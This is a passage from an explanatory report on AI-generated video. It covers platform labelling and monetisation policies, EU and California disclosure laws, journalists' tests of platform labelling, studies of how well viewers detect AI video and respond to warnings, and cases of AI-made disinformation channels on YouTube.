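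The two sides are also concerned with different people. Most people who post AI video have little reason to remove a watermark, so a general system could tell viewers that a great many clips are AI-generated. Friedl is more concerned with the smaller number who set out to deceive and will take the trouble to avoid a watermark. The maker of the McConnell picture had a motive to deceive but still left the mark in, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

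## Labelling rules and how well they are kept

A mark in a file helps viewers only if a platform reads it and labels the video. Most large platforms have promised to do this, and laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to supply the marks. When journalists tested five platforms in March 2026, the best labelled two-thirds of their AI posts, and the worst labelled about one in seven AI images.

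### YouTube's disclosure rule

YouTube asks people uploading a video whether they used AI to make or meaningfully alter realistic content. The rule covers misleading edits to real footage and realistic scenes that never happened, such as a tornado heading for a real city. It also covers AI music that is a video's main focus, even when the pictures need no disclosure.

Until May 2026, YouTube put most of its AI labels in the expanded description. Only videos on sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections or finance had a prominent label, according to The Next Web. The label for realistic AI video now appears below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* notes that this gives musicians a reason to choose animated AI visuals, which avoid the prominent label.

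YouTube's automatic labelling checks for Content Credentials and Google's SynthID watermark and also analyses the footage, The Next Web reported. Uploaders can remove most labels they think are wrong, but not one that a human reviewer has added. If a clip from another company's generator has neither marker, only a reviewer can stop the uploader from removing a correct label. YouTube's announcement did not include figures for how often reviewers step in or how often the software is wrong.

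Labels based on Content Credentials can also be permanent, but YouTube's announcement and help page describe this rule slightly differently. The announcement limits permanent labels to files whose Content Credentials show that AI generated everything, while the help page includes any content with Content Credentials. Read literally, the help page would also cover genuine footage signed by a camera, though YouTube presumably means credentials that mention AI.

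People who consistently fail to disclose AI-generated or altered video when required risk losing their videos or their place in the YouTube Partner Program, which pays uploaders a share of advertising and subscription income. A label by itself affects neither recommendations nor pay, so an honest uploader loses little by disclosing. But someone passing off an invented flood as news has a strong reason to lie, because viewers would be less likely to believe a labelled clip.

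### What YouTube will not pay for

Separate rules decide which channels can earn money. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious content" as one against "inauthentic content", and a year later it divided that rule into three categories. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) presented this as a stricter policy. YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, said "there's no change in our underlying policy at all", according to Search Engine Journal. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) agreed that only the wording had changed. YouTube now describes the categories as follows:

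- Generic or repetitive content looks as if it came from a template, such as videos that put the same characters in the same situation with the same outcome.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content relies on shock or emotional manipulation. Examples include repeated scenes of animals in distress and realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died.
- AI personas on sensitive topics pose as human experts on health, law, money or politics, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies.

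Reviewers apply these rules to whole channels. They cannot watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most popular videos, and those that account for most of its watch time. Using AI does not by itself count against a channel, and YouTube's examples of content that can earn money include an original character and story visualised with AI. Bandar Apna Dost, the Indian monkey channel at the top of Kapwing's earnings list, might break the first rule because many of its videos are variations on the same scenes, and a reviewer would have to decide whether they vary enough.

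YouTube also has quality rules for videos made for children. It counts confusing videos without a clear storyline against a channel, and says these are often mass-produced or automatically generated. It can stop paying channels that focus on poor-quality children's videos. The rule against confusing videos would apply to a jumbled AI cartoon but not a coherent one, so it is much narrower than Fairplay's proposed ban.

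Videos that cannot earn money can still stay on YouTube if they follow its other rules. A channel could therefore lose its income over a realistic clip of an invented disaster while the clip remains available to viewers. Withholding pay should discourage people who post slop for advertising money, but it does little to deter those who want to spread a false story or sell something.

YouTube went further with music in December 2026. It is excluding tracks made entirely with AI from its music subscription payouts (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). Unlike the July categories, this rule applies regardless of quality or subject matter. Hutchinson expects questions about where YouTube draws the line. A musician who sings over an AI backing track presumably still qualifies, but someone who only edits the lyrics might not.

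### Channel removals and mistakes

In January 2026 Kapwing rechecked its list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels and found that 16 had disappeared or were empty. Together they had 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*. Those views are about 7.5% of the 63 billion Kapwing counted for slop channels in 2025.

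News reports, including Constantin's, generally said YouTube had terminated all 16 channels. Roth reports in *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing* that YouTube confirmed removing 11 of them for spam. Another had lost its place in the Partner Program, and owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest. YouTube's *Spam Policy* covers coordinated networks of channels and attempts to boost engagement by misleading viewers, so the company could remove these channels without a rule against AI slop.

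In December 2025, YouTube closed Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that made fake film trailers with AI. They had more than a billion views between them, and YouTube acted after repeated policy violations, according to the OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).

Google researchers have described a system that works on a much larger scale. According to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, it looks for groups of accounts rather than judging videos one at a time. One part converts scripts into numbers to find stories built on the same template, and checks for publishing schedules that no person could keep up. Another part groups accounts that seem to share a technical source. If enough accounts in a group use one template, the system terminates the whole group. In six months it closed about 50,000 groups,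 containing 130,000 channels. Google has not confirmed that YouTube uses the system.

The researchers report that appeals overturned fewer than 1% of terminations. That could still mean up to 500 groups, or about 1,300 channels at the average group size. The figure excludes people who never appealed or who wrongly lost an appeal. Fstoppers notes that a reinstated channel does not get back the audience it lost while it was closed. An ordinary media company can also look suspicious to such a system, because its channels may share templates and upload on the same schedule.

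Human creators complain about recommendations as well as removals. According to Constantin, YouTube's recommendation system now favours hosts who appear on camera. This would disadvantage people who narrate explainers without showing their faces, even if they never use AI and no reviewer ever flags them. YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. Critics questioned whether the answers would be accurate, and whether Google would use them to train its own video generators. Nobody has published a count of the human-made channels affected, so it is unclear how common these mistakes are.

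### Searching for a person's face

YouTube also has a tool that looks for videos using a person's likeness. People who opt in upload a picture of their face, the software searches YouTube for matches, and they can ask YouTube to remove those videos through its privacy complaints process. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) compared the tool with Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. YouTube began developing it with the talent agency CAA in December 2024, and early testers included the YouTubers MrBeast and Marques Brownlee. In September 2025 YouTube promised access to everyone in its Partner Program, and in May 2026 it opened the tool to all adults.

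This method compares faces and leaves it to the person shown to say which videos are false, so the software does not need to recognise traces of a generator. But it protects only people who have given YouTube a picture of themselves, and it cannot detect videos of a fake flood or an invented person. In May it also missed cloned voices, which YouTube planned to cover later in the year. Hutchinson reported in December that YouTube was extending it to AI copies of creators' content.

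### TikTok and Meta

TikTok requires uploaders to disclose AI content, and adds labels itself when it finds Content Credentials or its own hidden watermark. In July 2026 it said it had labelled more than three billion videos (Gupta, 2026, *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok*). The figure in November 2025 was 1.3 billion, so TikTok added about 1.7 billion labels in roughly eight months, or about seven million a day. That is about 6% of the 117 million daily posts that researchers estimated in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the number of posts may have grown and some labels may be on older videos. There is no reliable count of AI uploads, so the number TikTok missed is unknown.

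TikTok was also testing software that looks for accounts devoted to AI spam about politics and current events, financial advice and medicine. These priorities are sensible, since bad advice on such subjects can do damage, but they leave out children's videos, the category in which Kapwing found the most slop. Donatas Smailys, who runs Billo, a marketing company that relies on human creators, told Gupta that TikTok's real aim was to protect the performance of its advertising.

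Early in 2026 TikTok was testing a slider that lets viewers reduce the AI-generated videos in their For You feed, according to Particle News' *YouTube purges major AI slop channels*, and Pinterest already offered a similar setting for AI images.

Meta labels AI content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly by reading Content Credentials, according to The Next Web. It allows AI-generated content that meets its ordinary rules and lets people personalise their feeds to avoid things they don't want to see, according to Michigan Public (2025). Much of Instagram's content is video, but when Meta promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI images, it made no such commitment for video, according to The Washington Post.

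### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI generators to mark their output, has applied since 2 August 2026. People who use AI professionally must also visibly label deepfakes, which the law defines to include realistic images, sound and video of existing places and events as well as people. The EU has designed icons for these labels, according to *Safer and more transparent AI* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Act's definition of a user leaves out personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who posts a fake celebrity endorsement as a joke does not have to label it.

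The Act's labelling duties fall on those who make or use AI systems, so YouTube has to mark video from its own generators but not every clip users upload. The Next Web wrongly wrote before August that the Act would require platforms to label AI content. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, mentions marking deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce the risks they create.

Generators already on sale had a later deadline for the marking duty. Indicator reported that AI providers in the EU had until 2 December to make their output detectable. It counted 82 signatories to the relevant part of the code of practice, and only they had agreed to build public checking tools. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

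California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), providers of AI generators must put a hidden record in AI images, video and sound that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and a free tool for checking whether content came from their own system. If a company that licenses the generator disables the hidden record, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

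| Date | Where | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Professional users label deepfakes, and new generators mark their output |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Generators include a hidden record, and their makers provide checking tools |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Generators already on sale mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must not knowingly strip records of origin, and sites must not knowingly offer generators that omit them |
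| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and voice recorders offer to record where footage came from |

EU authorities can fine a company that breaks the labelling rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. California charges $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a new one, so a single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million. The total could be much higher if a court treated each unmarked clip as a separate violation.

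China and India make platforms do more. Since September 2025 China has required them to check uploads for AI marks and label videos according to the strength of the evidence. A platform labels a video as AI-generated if the file's hidden metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform's own software detects signs of AI generation. This would be a useful model elsewhere, since viewers can see how much to rely on the label. Since February 2026 India has required large platforms to ask uploaders whether they used AI and to take technical steps to check the answers. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, concentrates on the companies that supply generative AI, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

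### How many test posts got a label

The online publication Indicator ran the first systematic test of platforms' labelling. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, its journalists published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the results and said that labelling was still improving.

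Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Instagram's figure covers only images and the others combine images with videos, so none of them shows how often the platforms label video. The tests were also easier than the real task in one respect, since all the March material came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Clips from an obscure generator, or clips altered to remove the marks, would probably have been labelled less often. But many ordinary uploaders disclose their AI use, so some content that an automatic system would miss still gets labelled.

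In October 2025, The Washington Post tested a Sora clip on eight platforms. The test was much smaller, but it showed more clearly what the platforms themselves did, because the reporters had checked that the file contained Content Credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in the description and said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. YouTube's new label position should fix the visibility problem, at least for videos that its systems identify.

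### Generators' failures and platforms' failures

The generator in the Post's test had attached Content Credentials to the video, so the platforms were responsible for the missing labels. TikTok and LinkedIn had both said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but did not do so in the test. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard.

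Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms use data from the marks internally without displaying it. He expected more to start displaying it within months, and Indicator's March results suggest that some did.

Generators caused some of the failures in March. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos made on its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the coalition that runs the standard. Google had been inconsistent in October but was marking its output more reliably by March. Results also varied with the device Indicator used to upload a file, possibly because some devices or apps drop the attached record before it reaches the platform.

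Comparing the platforms helps estimate how much each side is to blame. If all five received similar files, at least two-thirds of the files could be identified somehow, because LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%. Instagram labelled 14%, so more than 50 percentage points of its shortfall would be its own fault. The remaining third could be due to unmarked files or to weaknesses that all the platforms share. The estimate is rough because Instagram's figure covers only images, the mix of files may have differed, and some platforms may have found AI content with detectors rather than by reading marks.

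Meta has the weakest excuse, since it owns both a generator and the platform that did worst, and could label its own output on Instagram without waiting for any other company. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, was more cautious and wanted companies with real technical obstacles to describe them precisely so that others could help.

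California's 2027 ban on stripping records of origin targets what all eight platforms did to the Post's clip. It applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users, but only where keeping the record is technically feasible. Compression breaks the original signature, so platforms may argue that they cannot preserve it, although they could sign a new record for the compressed copy. The measure, which the governor signed in 2025, would also require large platforms to show users any available information about whether AI had made or altered a file, the Post reported at the time.

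Generator companies were slow to meet the August deadline too. That month Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, looked for public checking tools from 13 companies with enough users to come under the California law as it then stood. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the avatar maker HeyGen and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated tool. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one company's tool recognised every image from its own generator. That is a poor result, because detection should be easiest when a company is looking for a mark it chose itself.

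## Whether viewers can tell, and whether labels help

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, people trying to tell AI video from real video judged 57–66% of clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they knew that some of the clips were fake. Labels make people doubt an AI video more, but many still believe part of what it shows.

### How often people are right

The largest test, Runway's *The Turing Reel* (January 2026), showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips each. Ten were real stock footage, and Runway's Gen-4.5 model generated the other ten from the first frames of real clips. People judged 57.1% of the clips correctly. Runway generated each clip only once, so it did not pick out the most convincing ones, but a low score is good publicity for its product.

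Runway's headline result was that fewer than 10% of people could tell the difference, based on the 99 people (9.5%) who got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. But if everyone had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 8% would reach 15 by luck. Someone who is right 70% of the time would score below 15 in more than half of attempts. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a small group has a special skill, and it does not show that everyone else was guessing.

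For DF26, the test built on clips of one person speaking, Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI clips and 76.0% of the real ones. They called 24% of the real clips fake, so people guessing "fake" at the same rate would have caught only about 24% of the AI clips. The researchers call 52.6% barely above chance, which is therefore too pessimistic.

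For RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues asked 20 students to judge the crisis clips as real, generated or uncertain. Three students judged each clip, making more than 53,000 judgments in total, or about 2,700 per student. They correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips but mistook 22.8% of the real ones for generated.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, tested 40 people on five-second clips from Google's Veo 3.1. The clips showed events such as a match going into a glass of water, with no recognisable people. The participants were right 66.4% of the time.

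*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result by far. Ten people judged ASMR videos, which are close-ups of soothing actions and sounds such as cutting, brushing and tapping, and were right 87.5% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Video Reality Test*, put the figure at about 89%.

| Test | People | AI clips caught | Real clips recognised | Balanced accuracy |
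|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | 56.1% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Shykula and colleagues (DF26) | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Liang and colleagues (RA-Bench) | 20 | 60.3% | 71.9% | 66.1% |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 63.8% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Wang and colleagues (ASMR) | 10 | not given | not given | 87.5% |

The ASMR figure needs some caution because it is inconsistent with the 70% F1 score the researchers also report. They describe a test with equal numbers of real and AI clips, where 87.5% accuracy would normally give an F1 of at least 86%.

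*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy on deepfake video ranged from 58% to 89% in earlier studies. In one of those studies, people detected 71% of the fakes that the researchers had classed as easy and 25% of those classed as very difficult.

### Why the scores differ

How often viewers spot AI-generated video depends heavily on which generator made it. On the same crisis scenes, RA-Bench's reviewers caught 75.8% of clips from the open-source generator OmniWeaving, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0, which are both commercial. All 20 reviewers did better on open-source generators than on commercial ones. Kling and Seedance together made half of the 633 clips that fooled all five people who judged them.

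The pattern was reversed in DF26, where viewers caught about three-quarters of the clips from two commercial generators, Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, but no more than 52% from any open-source one. One test showed events such as disasters and accidents, and the other showed a single person talking. A generator may be convincing at one and poor at the other, so there is no fixed ranking of generators by how well they fool people.

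Some fakes were harder to spot when the generator started from a real image. DF26's viewers caught 45.4% of the clips that the open-source generator LTX made from text alone, but 25.2% of those it made from a real first frame. They called real clips fake almost as often as they caught these fakes, so they could barely tell the two apart. Wan 2.2 showed a similar drop, from 52.1% to 33.6%, but HunyuanVideo did not. Three software detectors did much better than people on the LTX clips, with AUCs of about 80–84%.

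People also judge some subjects more accurately than others. In Runway's test they were right 58–65% of the time on clips of faces, hands and human actions, but only 45–47% on animals and architecture. Most people know how a person moves much better than how a particular animal does. Older kinds of fake are also easier to spot. The volunteers who caught 52.6% of DF26's AI clips caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two collections made up largely of face swaps and altered speech. They did about equally well on the real clips from all three.

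Sound probably explains some of the high ASMR score. The ASMR test was the only one of the five that clearly included sound, and a knife whose sound does not match the cut is an obvious clue. When Wang and colleagues gave language models sound as well as pictures, their accuracy rose by about five percentage points on the most realistic clips. Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) earlier compared how well people judged political speeches as text, audio and video. Sound helped, and people were better at recognising fakes than many had expected, according to The Tech's *Seeing is Believing, Hearing is Revealing* (2024).

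The ASMR test was easier in other ways too. Some of its clips ran for more than 20 seconds, which gave errors more time to appear, while three of the other tests used five-second clips. Some of its ten participants were video-generation researchers. Three of its four generators were open-source models, and people did worse (81%) on the fourth, Veo 3.1 Fast. None of these studies varied only clip length or only viewers' expertise, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

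Accuracy varies as much between people as between tests. In RA-Bench, individual reviewers caught between 18.8% and 87.5% of generated clips and recognised between 13.7% and 93.3% of real ones. These figures partly reflect how suspicious each reviewer was, since someone who calls nearly everything fake will catch most fakes.

All five tests asked people to look for AI, which people rarely do when scrolling through a feed. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an older British experiment with 1,093 participants, compared the two situations. Without a warning, about a third of people reported something out of the ordinary, but those who had seen a deepfake were no more likely to do so than those who had seen only genuine videos. When warned that one of five videos was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked it out, according to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes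 even with prior warnings*. Choosing at random would have given about 20%.

Even an alert viewer will mistake many real videos for AI-generated ones. If a fifth of a feed is AI-generated and a viewer judges it as accurately as RA-Bench's reviewers did, then out of 1,000 videos they would suspect 121 of the 200 AI videos and 182 of the 800 real ones. About 60% of those suspicions would be wrong.

### Age and training

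There is little good evidence on how age affects detection, because researchers have mostly tested students and younger adults. Shi and colleagues tested nobody over 48. In *Seeing is no longer Believing* (2026), a student project at Maastricht University, 109 people were right 52.4% of the time, and neither age, confidence nor political views predicted how well they did. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect of age.

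Studies of related material suggest that older people may be worse at spotting AI video. In interviews and tests for *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, from June 2026, older adults were confident that they could spot AI-made presenters in short health videos but had no consistent way of doing so. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, older people were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced photographs for real ones. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study of people aged 18–64 in which older German speakers detected AI-generated audio less often than younger ones. None of these studies measured how well people over 65 judge current AI video, so they are a reason to test that group but don't show that it does worse.

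People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can spot deepfakes, whatever their age. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites an experiment in which people overestimated their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos.

Training helps a little with still pictures. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes an earlier study in which people with no training judged 48.2% of real and AI-generated faces correctly, about the same as guessing. After seeing material that pointed out common flaws in AI pictures, people got 59% right. Such training goes out of date as generators stop making those flaws.

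Eye-tracking suggests another way to train people to spot fake video. One clip that Shi and colleagues used shows an orange ball rolling quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who missed the fake had looked more at other parts of the picture than at the tennis ball. Advice to watch the background as well as the main action might therefore stay useful for longer than a list of particular faults, but it would need testing.

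### Believing a video after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments on people who had learned beforehand that a video was fake. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and swapped in another's face. A comparison group watched the real recording with noise from a slot machine covering the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their rating.

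The second experiment, with 275 people, had the fullest design. The table gives the share who thought Carter guilty because of the video.

| What people saw before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| A general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| A warning that this video was a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The share was 10.4% in the comparison group, which could not hear the confession, so the specific warning removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

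Some people may have disbelieved the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who agreed that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people (54%) still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Half of the people who knew it was fake still believed the confession.

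One weakness is that Carter and his crime were both made up. Some participants may have judged him guilty the way they would a film character, while knowing he was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out explanations of this kind. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas someone watching a fake video of a well-known politician can compare it with years of other information.

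A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with a different kind of claim. Its two experiments each had 1,250 participants in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. Some first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content was probably false. Those who saw the warning blamed the politician less than people who watched the video without it, but more than people who read the same account and saw no video.

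The researchers think this may happen because the warning leaves a gap in the story. People learn that the accusation is fake, but they still don't know who was driving, and the politician is the only suspect they have heard of. If so, a warning would work better with a true account of what happened, which a fact-checker can sometimes provide but a platform's automatic label cannot.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable. In the second experiment, a voice introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The damaging introduction and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a respected witness and no warning. In the first experiment, people believed the witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because British listeners notice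 faults in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is their own.

Deepfakes can reduce support for politicians even when viewers suspect the footage is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in the United States and the Netherlands that found this effect. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

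A fake video can give people false memories without changing their politics much. In the research behind PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of people falsely remembered a made-up event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake the researchers made themselves and 25% after a better one from a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest, and there was none for one of the two stories. This partly supports Simon and Altay's doubts about AI and elections, though better fakes produced more false memories, and the quality of fakes has improved since.

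### What a label says and where it appears

People can remember whether a video was labelled real or fake. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises research in which participants watched real and fake videos of Joe Biden, each labelled as one or the other. They later correctly recalled the source of 93.8% of the fake statements and 84.2% of the real ones. Poor memory is therefore unlikely to explain why people go on using what they saw in a labelled video. However, participants wrongly remembered about one in six real statements as fake, despite the labels.

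The wording of a warning affects what people doubt. The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment did not make people more likely to think that the particular video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, for both the real recording and the deepfake. The researchers recommend that platforms avoid general warnings, because these warnings spread doubt without helping anyone identify a fake.

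The deepfake warnings in these experiments tell viewers that an event did not happen, while YouTube's and TikTok's labels tell them only that somebody used AI, which is also true of many harmless or accurate videos. A viewer who sees "AI" on a history video still has to work out whether the history is right.

The experimental warnings were also much harder to miss than the label on a Short, which people can swipe past without reading. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone for at least five seconds before the video, and they accept that real labels may work less well.

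Labels may do even less to reduce how much AI slop people watch. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. Feeds favour clips that get attention, so a label could make viewers more sceptical of a clip without making the platform recommend it less.

### Videos without a label

When a platform labels some fakes, viewers may assume the unlabeled ones are real. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and the best-known evidence for it comes from written news headlines. Spearing and colleagues point out that other studies found the opposite, that warnings about AI lowered trust in both true and false content. Each participant in their own study saw only one video, so the researchers could not test how a warning affects viewers' judgment of the next video.

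A viewer who notices accurate labels on many clips has some reason to trust an unlabelled one more. But people who want to deceive take care to avoid labels, so this trust would be least justified for the clips that do the most damage.

### Doubting real footage

Watching AI videos can also make people doubt the real ones they see next, even when the AI videos are clearly labeled. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested this at the MIT Media Lab with 100 people. One group first watched AI-generated videos clearly labeled as AI, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their own judgment, and feeling less socially connected.

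Participants' doubts were mistaken in the experiment, where every later video was genuine. In a feed that mixes genuine and AI-generated videos, some extra doubt would be sensible, and lower confidence might be more accurate than the overconfidence other researchers have found. The study suggests that a label can tell people which video is AI-generated but may not protect their trust in the next one.

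Looking for AI also changes how people watch. Shi and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements while they watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence, and then while they watched 20 different clips and said whether each was AI-generated. During the second task, their eyes made longer jumps across the AI clips and rested for less time on each point. In one clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while a second stick appears from nowhere. People describing the scene mostly watched the balloon, while people looking for AI paid more attention to the sticks.

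People's opinion of whether a clip was AI-generated affected where they looked, but whether it actually was made almost no difference. When they wrongly judged an AI clip to be real, they had looked at more points in it, possibly because they kept searching for a fault and found none.

The preprint *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* concludes that merely knowing a video might be fake could turn relaxed viewing into a search for mistakes. Its experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it asked participants outright to find AI. Everyone also did the describing task first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference. Few other researchers have looked at the question. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review from September 2026, found only two studies of AI-made or manipulated video, both about deepfakes.

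### Dismissing a genuine video as fake

The liar's dividend depends on people believing a false claim that real footage is AI-generated, but many are ready to suspect real footage without any such claim. RA-Bench's reviewers judged 22.8% of genuine crisis clips to be AI-generated, and Runway's participants judged 42% of real clips to be. Both groups knew that the tests contained fakes, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary viewing.

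Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people a genuine recording with a false warning that it was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, the warning cut the share who believed the real confession from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the vegan influencer experiment, the share fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who saw the warning still believed the footage in both experiments.

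A guilty person's denial would probably be less convincing than the warnings in these experiments, which appeared to come from the platform. The platform has no obvious reason to lie about a stranger, but viewers know that a politician caught on camera has a strong reason to lie. A mistaken label from the platform may therefore be more dangerous than a denial, because the accused person can cite it. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of real videos would regularly produce such mistakes.

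The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested false denials in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had only read about it, but largely failed to when people had seen it on video. This is the best evidence against a large liar's dividend for video, but the experiments predate generators that can make a convincing scene with matching speech. A false denial becomes more plausible as viewers learn what generators can do, and the results from the MIT Media Lab suggest that even honestly labelled AI video adds to their doubts.

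## People misled by AI video

It is much easier to show that many people watched a false AI video than that anyone believed it, acted on it or lost money. The documented cases from 2025 and 2026 include all of these effects, but the most-viewed cases tend to have the least evidence of harm.

### Invented attacks in war news

On 2 January 2026 a YouTube channel called Expert News posted a video falsely claiming that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital investigations team, linked the channel to 25 others that posted in English and Russian. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated newsreaders at digital news desks. Many videos summarised real events, and those reporting invented events, such as strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, used the same neutral tone.

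The investigators found the network without a detector. One channel's video descriptions still included a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. Some videos on one channel carried another channel's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

The network's 1.8 billion views are a poor measure of how many people the false stories misled. One channel accounts for more than half of the views. The total also covers each channel's whole lifetime, and the oldest account dates from 2007, long before the AI videos began. DFRLab did not report how many people watched the Mykolaiv video, or whether anyone acted on it. The case does show that a network that invents attacks can reach a very large audience and stay online. On 23 March 2026, 23 of its 26 channels were still active.

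A similar network had appeared in Canada a year earlier. Its AI-generated news channels promoted stories about election fraud and Alberta separatism and reached millions of people, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025). YouTube suspended most of the channels during the investigation.

### Stories of collapse in Democratic-run states

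In January 2026, President Donald Trump posted two clips from a YouTube channel that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. CNN debunked the claim that month (Stan, 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*). In August, Semafor investigated the channel and others like it and found AI-assisted videos about companies fleeing California, empty grocery shelves and mass teacher resignations.

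Some of the stories began with real news. One video combined reports of a Wells Fargo branch closing in Iowa and a new office in South Florida to claim that the bank was moving to Florida and taking $16 billion with it. The video had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments when Semafor checked. The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whom many of the videos attacked, said that YouTube had removed more than 700 accounts since January after working with the office to identify them. That figure includes accounts that broke YouTube's rules in various ways.

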